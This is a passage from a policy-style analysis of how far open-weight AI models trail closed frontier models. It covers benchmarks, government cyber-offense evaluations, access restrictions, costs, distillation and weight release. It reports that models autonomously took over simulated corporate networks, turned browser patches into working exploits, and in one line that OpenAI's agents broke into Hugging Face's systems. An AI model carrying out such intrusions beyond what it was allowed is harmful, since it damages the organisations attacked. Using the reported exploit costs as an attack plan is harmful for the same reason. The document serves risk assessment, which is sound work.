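| Muse Spark (Meta) | Closed | 8 April 2026 | 155.11 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI, China) | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score at least 151.60, came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6, a lag of five months.

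This lag is uncertain because the frontier rises in steps, one for each record-breaking model, and a small change in a score can move the match to a different step. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, its match would have been GPT-5, and the lag would have been 256 days. An error of that size is quite possible, since Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The lag of a single model is therefore too unreliable to build a scenario on.

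Epoch AI deals with this by averaging over many days and allowing for noise. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Requiring the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score raises the lag by half, to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

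In an earlier analysis, from October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average gap since January 2023 at 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points. That analysis averaged over score levels instead of days. The later figure of four months lies inside the earlier interval, so the two are only weak evidence that the gap widened. The gap also varied a lot over time. In mid-2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

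A lag also depends on the day of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied the simple rule to another composite index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither its score nor the score it had matched had changed. The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. If a new leader appears every r days and each is ℓ days behind at release, the average lag over all days is ℓ + r/2, which is longer than the lag at release for the same models. With a lag of 64 days at release and a new leader every 90 days, the average is 109 days.

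The answer also depends on which models the actor is willing to run. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. A government department or company that refused to run Chinese models was about three months further behind than one that was willing to.

### Why tests disagree

A general index averages over many skills, but scenario writers often care about one. Cyber skills have the best data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In October Epoch AI published a separate estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also includes a September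 test of visual reasoning, in which models answered questions about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, index of cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
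| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | Best open-weight models | About 7 months |

AISI's narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as reverse engineering, cryptography, or finding and exploiting a software flaw. They have four difficulty levels: 18 are for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

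The simulated networks test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one, called The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Reaching the goal takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then. AISI gives this evidence less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or because it handles long tasks poorly.

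Combining both tests gives AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On AISI's tests, the cyber gap had narrowed. Barry's later figure of 6 to 7 months does not necessarily mean that it stopped narrowing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that figure counts back from late October, but Z.ai had unveiled GLM-5.3 in mid-August. The model's lag at that point would have been four or five months, close to AISI's result for GLM-5.2.

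Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that one model can lag by very different amounts on different measures. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its cyber skills together in July. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, and it completed the whole attack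 in one run out of ten.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks much better than GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one of the test suites, but Kimi K3 still had no verified solutions in the hardest set.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the difference between Kimi K3's general and cyber results. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of attacks, and a model trained on them could become good at programming without learning to write exploits. This explanation fits the scores, but it rests on an accusation, and a company that did little security training would get the same result.

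Public benchmarks can also make the lag look too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The choice of test matters too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That result alone would suggest that there was no lag, but GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a flaw into a working attack.

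Some errors instead understate what open-weight models can do. AISI thinks its results do so slightly, because it ran the models through outside hosts and made no special effort to get the best out of them. Someone with time and a particular misuse in mind might make that effort.

### Recent jumps that a lag misses

Each lag in the table measures how long an open-weight model took to match a closed one. The calculation excludes capability levels that no open-weight model has reached, because the wait for those hasn't ended. So after a sudden jump at the frontier, the measured lag can stay the same for months while the real wait gets longer.

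AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Anthropic's model, announced on 7 April 2026, was a step up from earlier frontier models. AISI counts it and GPT-5.5, also from April, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Its July figure of a 4-to-7-month lag came from open-weight models that had caught up with closed models from November and February. AISI warned that this result doesn't predict whether later open-weight models will match the April jumps.

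A rough correction is possible if someone has estimated the size of the jump. Epoch AI researchers put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. If open-weight models follow the closed trend 4 to 7 months behind, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its April 2026 announcement, between March and June 2027. Without the correction, the expected match would fall between August and November 2026. Distillation or a sudden advance at an open-weight developer could bring the corrected dates forward, so they are only an illustration.

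The lag for a newer jump in capability also can't be measured yet. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no attack path planted by its designers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Until an open-weight model does the same, the only available figure for the lag is a minimum, counted from the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

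### Building and releasing

An open-weight lag is often quoted as a measure of how far behind the followers are. In fact it has two parts:

lag = (date the follower finishes its model − date the leader releases its own) + (date the follower publishes the weights − date it finishes)

The first part depends on capacity to build, and the second on what the follower decides to do with the model. If the follower never publishes the weights, the calculation excludes the model.

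One company's decision about whether to release weights can change the open-weight lag by months. Meta released the Llama models with open weights but kept the weights of Muse Spark, which scored 155.11 in April 2026, private. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that score 62 days earlier. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights on the day of release, the open-weight lag that month would have been two months instead of the five months given by Kimi K2.6, but nobody's ability to build advanced AI would have changed.

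Chinese developers make the same choice. Alibaba, which has published many models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its interface in March 2026. That model scored higher than the open-weight Kimi K2.5, so a comparison of open-weight models alone would have understated what Chinese companies could build at the time. Moonshot opened its service for Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the release of the weights for 27 July. If it kept to that date, 11 of the model's 95 days of lag came from the delay in releasing the weights.

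Leading developers also affect the measured lag when they hold back their best models. A new capability level then appears on the public record later, or not at all, and open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own four-month estimate. The measured lag therefore shrinks both when leaders withhold models and when followers release open weights, but only the releases give anyone else a model to use.

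### Who is permitted

Permission matters mainly for closed models, and in 2026 the developers and governments that grant it became more selective.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and eight other large US firms received it, while Chinese firms were barred, according to a post reproduced in a Romanian Mediafax report, *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September but limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

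In November OpenAI widened access to its cyber models, but still by invitation. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, and offered it to "select Daybreak Red customers" (Daybreak is its restricted-access programme for security work). Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Calif and Cisco were already using it, and OpenAI said it would expand access over time. Access to general capability was not restricted in this way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By December it was the best publicly available model in Raschka's comparison.

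A split release means that one model can have two capability levels. AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their safeguards off, but the versions on public sale have them on. Only a few approved users and government testers can therefore get the 76% on ExploitBench. Ordinary customers get less, and might get better results on this kind of work from Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't block any of the attacks. An analyst who enters the tested score for every customer of a closed model will greatly overcount the actors able to use it for cyberattacks. The level in U(L, t) should be the one each actor can reach under its own terms of access.

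Restrictions also matter less if a downloadable model does nearly as well. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models attack two simulated corporate networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved 81% of the objectives and a downloadable DeepSeek model achieved 73%, according to Mediafax's account of a *WIRED* report. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, the restricted model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. That is a much smaller gap than CAISI found on ExploitBench. But the Vals test and ExploitBench measure different skills, since a model can work through a weak network without inventing new exploits.

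Governments can also decide who may use a model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. The number of actors able to use Fable 5 fell at once, though nobody's money, skill or hardware had changed. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 a day later. Foreign users who lost Fable 5 could use GLM-5.2 instead, but it performed like models from the previous winter on AISI's cyber tests.

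Open-weight developers also restrict access, at least for a while. Axios reported in August that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. The White House's voluntary framework, however, reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders also benefit from unrestricted weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

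Counting the actors who can use closed models requires a short record, with dates, of who may use each one: everyone, everyone in certain countries, verified professionals, or a list of named organisations. The 13 Glasswing companies count as 13 actors, but the number of their employees who can use the model is not public.

### What inference costs

The price of a single request is a poor measure of who can afford serious work, which may take tens of millions of tokens, so it is better to price a whole task. The figures below are from AISI, Help Net Security and Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026). Lee had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users, and turn them into working attacks on six versions of the browser.

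| Task | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber task that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Narrow cyber task that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |
| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |
| One attempt at The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| | GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |
| Taking control of Zero Energy (median) | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |
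| | GPT-6 Astra | $429 |
| One working Firefox exploit | GLM-5.3 | about $1,000 |

Small companies and many individuals can afford all of this. At these prices, cost is a barrier to running thousands of attempts, but not to running one.

The low price per attempt overstates the savings, because attempts can fail. Analysts should instead compare the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one run out of ten, and the best closed models in six or seven. If a run of Kimi K3 cost the same as one of GLM-5.2, a completed attack would cost about $460. With a closed model that charged $85 a run and succeeded six times in ten, it would cost about $142. AISI's figures for narrow tasks avoid this problem by including only tasks that both models solved every time, but this excludes the hard tasks, where the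 more expensive model is worth its price.

The prices above assume that someone else runs the model. An actor that wants privacy, or fears being cut off, needs its own hardware. GLM-5.3 is built on a base model with 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At two bytes per weight, that is 1,400 gigabytes, which requires 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Compressed to one byte per weight, it fits on nine. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and needs 13 at one byte each. Long inputs require additional memory. At the early-2025 price of $25,000 per chip, the chips for a private copy of GLM-5.3 cost between $225,000 and $450,000. That is up to twice what Llama 3.1 405B needed, but GLM-5.3 is a far better model. Most mid-sized companies and any state could afford this. Few individuals could, but they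 can rent the same machines by the hour.

Smaller models eventually bring the cost down to that of a gaming computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs match frontier performance within a year. Its later scores fit that pattern. Qwen 3.5 Flash, an Alibaba model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.88 in February 2026, and OpenAI's o3 had scored higher ten months earlier. At half a byte per weight, a model of that size takes about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer card, though such heavy compression lowers quality somewhat. For a given capability, scenario writers could assume a delay of a few months before anyone can rent it without the developer's permission or own it for a few hundred thousand dollars, and about a year before it runs at home. The delay for home use is the least certain, because the 2025 finding predates models that work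 for hours on one task.

Prices describe what one more user pays, and they can't tell how many users the world's chips could serve at once. The limit can be estimated as follows:

tasks per day = chips used for inference × tokens per chip per day ÷ tokens per task

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of them, about 870,000, for inference. Suppose, for illustration, that each H100-equivalent processes 1,000 tokens a second. Together they would process about 75 trillion tokens a day. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so OpenAI could support about a million runs of that length a day. If the 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week all wanted a run on the same day, about one in 700 would get it. At 100 tokens a second, it would be one in 7,000. For chat, the 1,000-token rate would give each of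 the 700 million over 100,000 tokens a day, more than most people would ever use.

Chat is therefore available to nearly everyone with a connection, but long autonomous work at the frontier is scarce, and a rush of demand would raise its price or force providers to ration it. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They also report that inference can improve much more from one chip to the next than raw arithmetic speed does, so a count in H100-equivalents may understate how quickly the ability to use these models is growing. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A user in a third country usually depends on a data centre abroad, even when the weights are free.

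### Knowing how to apply a model

Skill has the weakest data of the four conditions, mostly from tests in which the model works without help. These tests set a lower limit on what a skilled user could do. AISI expects that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering it would each improve the Zero Energy results, but it didn't measure how much the models help a human attacker.

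The tests suggest that users need less expertise than before. In Zero Energy, the models received only an objective and worked out the methods themselves. Someone still had to set up a machine, connect the model to it and provide network access. A person who can do that may be able to start an attack they couldn't carry out themselves or even understand. The relevant skill to measure is therefore the ability to set up and supervise an agent, which many more people have than have ten years of security experience.

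Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. A post cited in Mediafax's report describes a comparison of the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese technology firms. After receiving Mythos Preview, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws, and their own security teams went from about four finds a month to 32. The gain shrinks to about 40% when they are compared with 26 large firms from outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, all large and well staffed, so the result shows what experts do with such a model, but not what new users would do. To measure skill properly, researchers would have to give the same model, budget and task to people with different levels of experience and compare their success rates.

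Taking the four conditions together for two cyber capabilities, as things stood in early December 2026, shows how the binding one can change:

| Condition | Completing The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts | Completing Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Obtainable | Yes, as downloadable weights (Kimi K3) | Only through OpenAI |
| Permitted | Everyone, in practice | Users whom OpenAI lets past its cyber safeguards |
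| Affordable | About $460 for ten attempts, at GLM-5.2's prices | $168 to $429 |
| Skill | Setting up and supervising an agent | The same |
| What limits the count | Skill | Permission |

The count in the left-hand column could be in the hundreds of thousands or the millions, depending on how many people can run an agent, and no company can reduce it. The right-hand column is probably limited to some dozens of organisations, and OpenAI could cut them all off in an afternoon. Prices in the two columns are about the same, so a measure based on cost would not have shown this difference.

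### Uptake

Adoption is much easier to survey than the ability to use a model. The best-known international figures are in Microsoft's AI diffusion reports, which rank countries on three indices that measure building and using AI separately. The frontier index compares each country's best model with the world's leading one. The infrastructure index covers the data-centre capacity for training and running models. The use index estimates the share of working-age people who have used an AI product in a given period. Microsoft derives it from anonymised data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for internet access, population and its share of each country's devices.

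Countries rank very differently in building AI and in using it. The United States leads in frontier models and infrastructure, but in late 2025 it ranked only 24th in use, with 28.3% of working-age people using AI. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked highest, at more than half, though neither has trained a frontier model. A country can evidently reach high uptake with other countries' models.

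The same figures are a poor substitute for U. An American who never opens a chatbot is about as able to use one as a Singaporean who opens it every day. The difference between 28.3% and more than half reflects habits, employers, schools and government campaigns at least as much as access. Shares also don't show how many users a country has. The United States, with roughly 210 million people of working age, had about 60 million users, several times the entire population of the Emirates.

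The index also doesn't record what people use, so someone who asked a free chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a company running frontier agents all night. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Much of that use is for reading, writing and coding, so it is weak evidence of how many biologists could apply a frontier model to an experiment.

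The number of people who use AI is a minimum for how many can use AI of some kind, but not for how many can use a frontier-class model, because most of the people counted may be using something older, smaller or more restricted. When a government limits a frontier model to its own citizens, as the United States did in June 2026, foreign users can switch to another chatbot the same day, and the uptake figures may not change.

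## How use turns into capacity to build, and the reverse

The number of builders, B, and the number of users, U, affect each other, so estimating both and then varying each one freely wrongly treats them as independent. An actor with access to a strong model can build a similar one more cheaply, and an actor that has built a model can let everyone else use it by publishing the weights.

### Distillation

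To distil a model, a developer sends it many tasks, keeps the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. In the original technique, from 2015, the weaker model learned to match the probabilities the stronger one assigned to all possible answers, not just its final choice. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies that sell API access don't expose enough information for that. Distillers of closed models therefore have to work with the text alone.

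*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four uses for the stronger model. It can write new training problems and solutions. It can supply step-by-step reasoning, which many developers hide to prevent this use. It can also remove errors and duplicates from a training set and grade the weaker model's work on tasks that are hard to check, such as converting a large codebase from one programming language to another.

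The best public figures on the scale of distillation come from Anthropic, which accuses three Chinese developers of it. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a count of permitted users would have left out all three.

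Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's share was only 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, which he expects had a negligible effect on the company's next large model. Yet about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's own R1 into smaller models. Both can be true because a small model that can't yet reason well has much more to gain.

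Estimates of how much compute distillation saves rest on scattered evidence. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI looked at Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models after further training on R1's answers. Matching their scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude more on MATH, a set of competition problems. Because the saving varied so much between tests, Ho also looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. Human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time over GPT-5 mini, which plausibly has several times fewer weights. Ho's estimate of a severalfold saving is only a weak guess, because these last two comparisons concern training data and model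 size, which don't convert easily into compute.

The estimated saving is much larger in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), where training a model with 8 billion weights takes 1.2 million GPU-hours from scratch and about 622 by distillation, a ratio of nearly 2,000. But that saving is for a small model and assumes someone else has already trained the teacher. Small students also score well below their teachers. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, its student with 32 billion weights 62.1%, and its student with 1.5 billion weights 33.8%.

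Ho expects hired talent to offset less of the gap. Researchers carry methods between companies, and public information can sometimes be enough. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But researchers move in both directions. Hiring also isn't strictly a way for use to turn into capacity to build, since a researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge, not access to a model.

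In the earlier worked count of builders, distillation divides the cost of reaching a level by a factor k, but only for actors that can query a model at or above that level. With k = 3 and the proportional rule, 15 companies could reach the $1 billion level instead of five. If the leading developers closed their services, the number would fall back towards five as the followers' stored data became outdated. The number of companies able to push the frontier forward wouldn't change much in either case, because those companies have no better model to copy. Applying k on top of a catch-up rate such as MIRI's 16x a year would count distillation twice, because that rate already includes whatever followers gained from it.

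### How much of the open-weight lag it explains

Anthropic claims that the three companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* goes further and calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese AI. CNAS infers that distillation is important because companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't invest so much in a technique that didn't help them, and because China's industry for expert-written training data is relatively undeveloped. This is good evidence that distillation is useful, which few people dispute, but it doesn't show how many months distillation saves.

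Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation saves far less than these accounts imply. He works at Zyphra, a developer that trains on other models' outputs. In his account, distilled data mostly gets a model started, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. At that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, so the developer must pay for the compute to generate them. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model can learn to reason this way without distilled examples, although less efficiently.

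Lambert agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less now that developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He still thinks it is very useful when a model enters a field where American companies are far ahead. He adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, so withholding only the newest models might achieve little.

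The dispute intensified in July 2026 over Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable (NDTV, *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed anything to Kimi K3's training.

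Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests the training data included text from some version of Claude. It doesn't establish which version, how the text got there, or how much it improved the model.

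CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies can settle the question. A clean test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Benchmark scores don't settle it either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a decision to spend limited resources on commercially useful skills.

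The follower model from the section on builders at least shows how much is at stake. In that model, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency g-fold. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor k, then losing it lengthens the lag by

ln k ÷ ln(4g) years.

A threefold saving is worth about five months if efficiency improves 3x a year, and about three and a half months at 10x. A saving of only 1.3x is worth about a month at either rate. Without distillation, the four-month average lag that Epoch AI measured in 2026 might have been five to nine months. In this model, losing distillation delays followers once, and they keep advancing at the same rate afterwards. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts an even milder effect: a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most and that a growing Chinese data industry would help to repair.

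### Further training on someone else's base

The R1 students are also the simplest example of building on another company's weights. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in 2025 by training Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on R1's answers. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, one pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Most of the computation had already gone into training Alibaba's base model and R1.

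Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines did its own pre-training for its first model, Inkling, but started the fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. The company therefore has its own base model, and losing access to Kimi would only make its post-training harder.

Large-scale further training could reasonably count as building. Post-training contributes much more to a model's final performance than it did a few years ago, and a company that does it at scale must supply chips, training problems and experienced staff. The resulting model can far outperform the base model, and no outside developer can withdraw it. Such companies control highly capable models and have many of the skills needed to train one from scratch.

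The counterargument is that these companies depend on the supplier's next release. If the supplier stops publishing its models, the companies keep the ones they have but fall behind as the frontier advances. This is a realistic risk, since Meta and Alibaba have both moved between open and closed releases.

A useful test is whether the actor could still reach the chosen level by the chosen date if nobody published another base model. Thinking Machines could plausibly pass by training a successor to Inkling, but a company that has only ever adapted Qwen would probably fail. The test has to apply to actors rather than products, because judging DeepSeek by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would make it look dependent on Alibaba, even though it trained R1 on its own base model. Companies that fail the test belong in a separate count of base-dependent developers. Adding them to B would make the ability to build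 look more widespread than it is, and that part of the count could collapse if two or three suppliers changed their policies.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run and fine-tune the model as soon as the weights are on suitable hardware. But the weights don't come with the training data, the training code, the results of failed experiments, a cluster or a team. The thief can't train the model's successor from the weights alone, and so falls behind again when the developer finishes a better model.

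Theft can still make building easier. Someone who has the weights can read the full probabilities that an API hides, so they can use the original, more informative form of distillation, and no provider can cut off their access. They can also train the stolen model further. An actor that already has chips and a skilled team would therefore gain much more capacity to build from the same weights than a criminal group would.

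There is little public evidence on this link. The closest example is the leak of Meta's first LLaMA weights in 2023, which let many people use a model that few of them could have trained. CNAS notes that American developers have since invested heavily in protecting their weights, but that distillation gets around those defences because it needs only the model's outputs.

A measure that assumes only published or commercially available models have users can miss actors who steal a model. One undisclosed theft adds only one actor to U, but that actor may be a hostile state with access to the developer's best internal model. If the thief then publishes the file, U jumps just as it would after a voluntary release.

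### AI that does AI research

A developer's best model can also help to build the next one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to work at a level Anthropic labels AL4, which people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure isn't independent evidence.

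If Claude did 26% of the work without taking any staff time and helped with nothing else, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74), so a 26% share doesn't mean that research goes 26% faster. The real gain could be larger, because Claude may also speed up work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments still have to wait for chips.

In April, Ho judged that such gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change in the next few years. He pointed out that companies with more chips can run more copies of the best models on their own research, so the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Followers can do this too, but with weaker models and fewer chips. MiniMax, for example, claims that its M2.7 was the first model to help with its own training.

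If this link becomes strong, estimates of latent capacity based on money, chips and staff will miss an important input. Two companies with equal budgets could have very different prospects if only one has a model that can run experiments well. Access to such models is hard to observe because it includes unreleased models and the amount of inference a developer sets aside for research. A developer could keep the advantage to itself by not selling its best model, since selling it to everyone would give rivals some of the same help. There is decent evidence that one company has automated part of its research, but hardly any on how much this changes who can keep up.

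### Publishing weights

The link from building to use is much easier to establish. Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 service in July 2026 but soon had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of compute. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, recounts that the full weights appeared on Hugging Face in late July. Outside companies could then run the model on their own chips. Chan, a China specialist quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, called this an "amplifying effect". By releasing its weights, a developer with little hardware can enable far more use than it could serve itself.

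Hardware still limits who can run a private copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. Loading them takes 35 H100s, or about $875,000 of chips at the early-2025 price, and working memory would require more. Many more actors can rent the model from a host.

The effect on U is therefore large, quick and permanent, while B doesn't change on the day of release. No trend in training costs can predict such a jump, because it depends on one company's decision. A measure must therefore include the release decision as a separate variable.

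A release can then help others build models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) lists fine-tuning, distillation and closer study as uses that open weights allow. Inkling's fine-tuning, for example, started with data from Kimi K2.5. Sequoia points out that the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs this way. Published methods spread as well. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot credits changes in architecture, data and training with making Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. One of those changes built on academic work published in late 2024, and Alibaba's latest models use a related design.

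### Incentives to build

Access affects the motive to build as well as the means. Cottier argued that actors who only want to use current AI have less incentive to compete when a model is available. He made exceptions for actors who want commercial sales or national security.

The exceptions turned out to include most of the actors that could afford to build. Three days after Kimi K3's launch, Alibaba announced its own 2.4-trillion-weight model and promised to publish the weights, although it backs Moonshot financially and could have sold access to Kimi K3. Thinking Machines pre-trained its own model, though it could have started from a Kimi base. Cottier's argument fits application companies better. Sequoia reports that Western ones are building on Chinese open models, but most could never have paid for a frontier training run, so their choice barely changes B.

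Wide access may discourage leading developers more than followers. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, argues that strong open-weight models slow frontier development by cutting the profits that closed developers can reinvest. Lambert agrees that they have this effect but doubts it is strong enough to stop OpenAI or Anthropic. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) describes a similar pressure in a theoretical model of competition, where a smaller company distills a leader's model and undercuts its price, while users benefit from better models.

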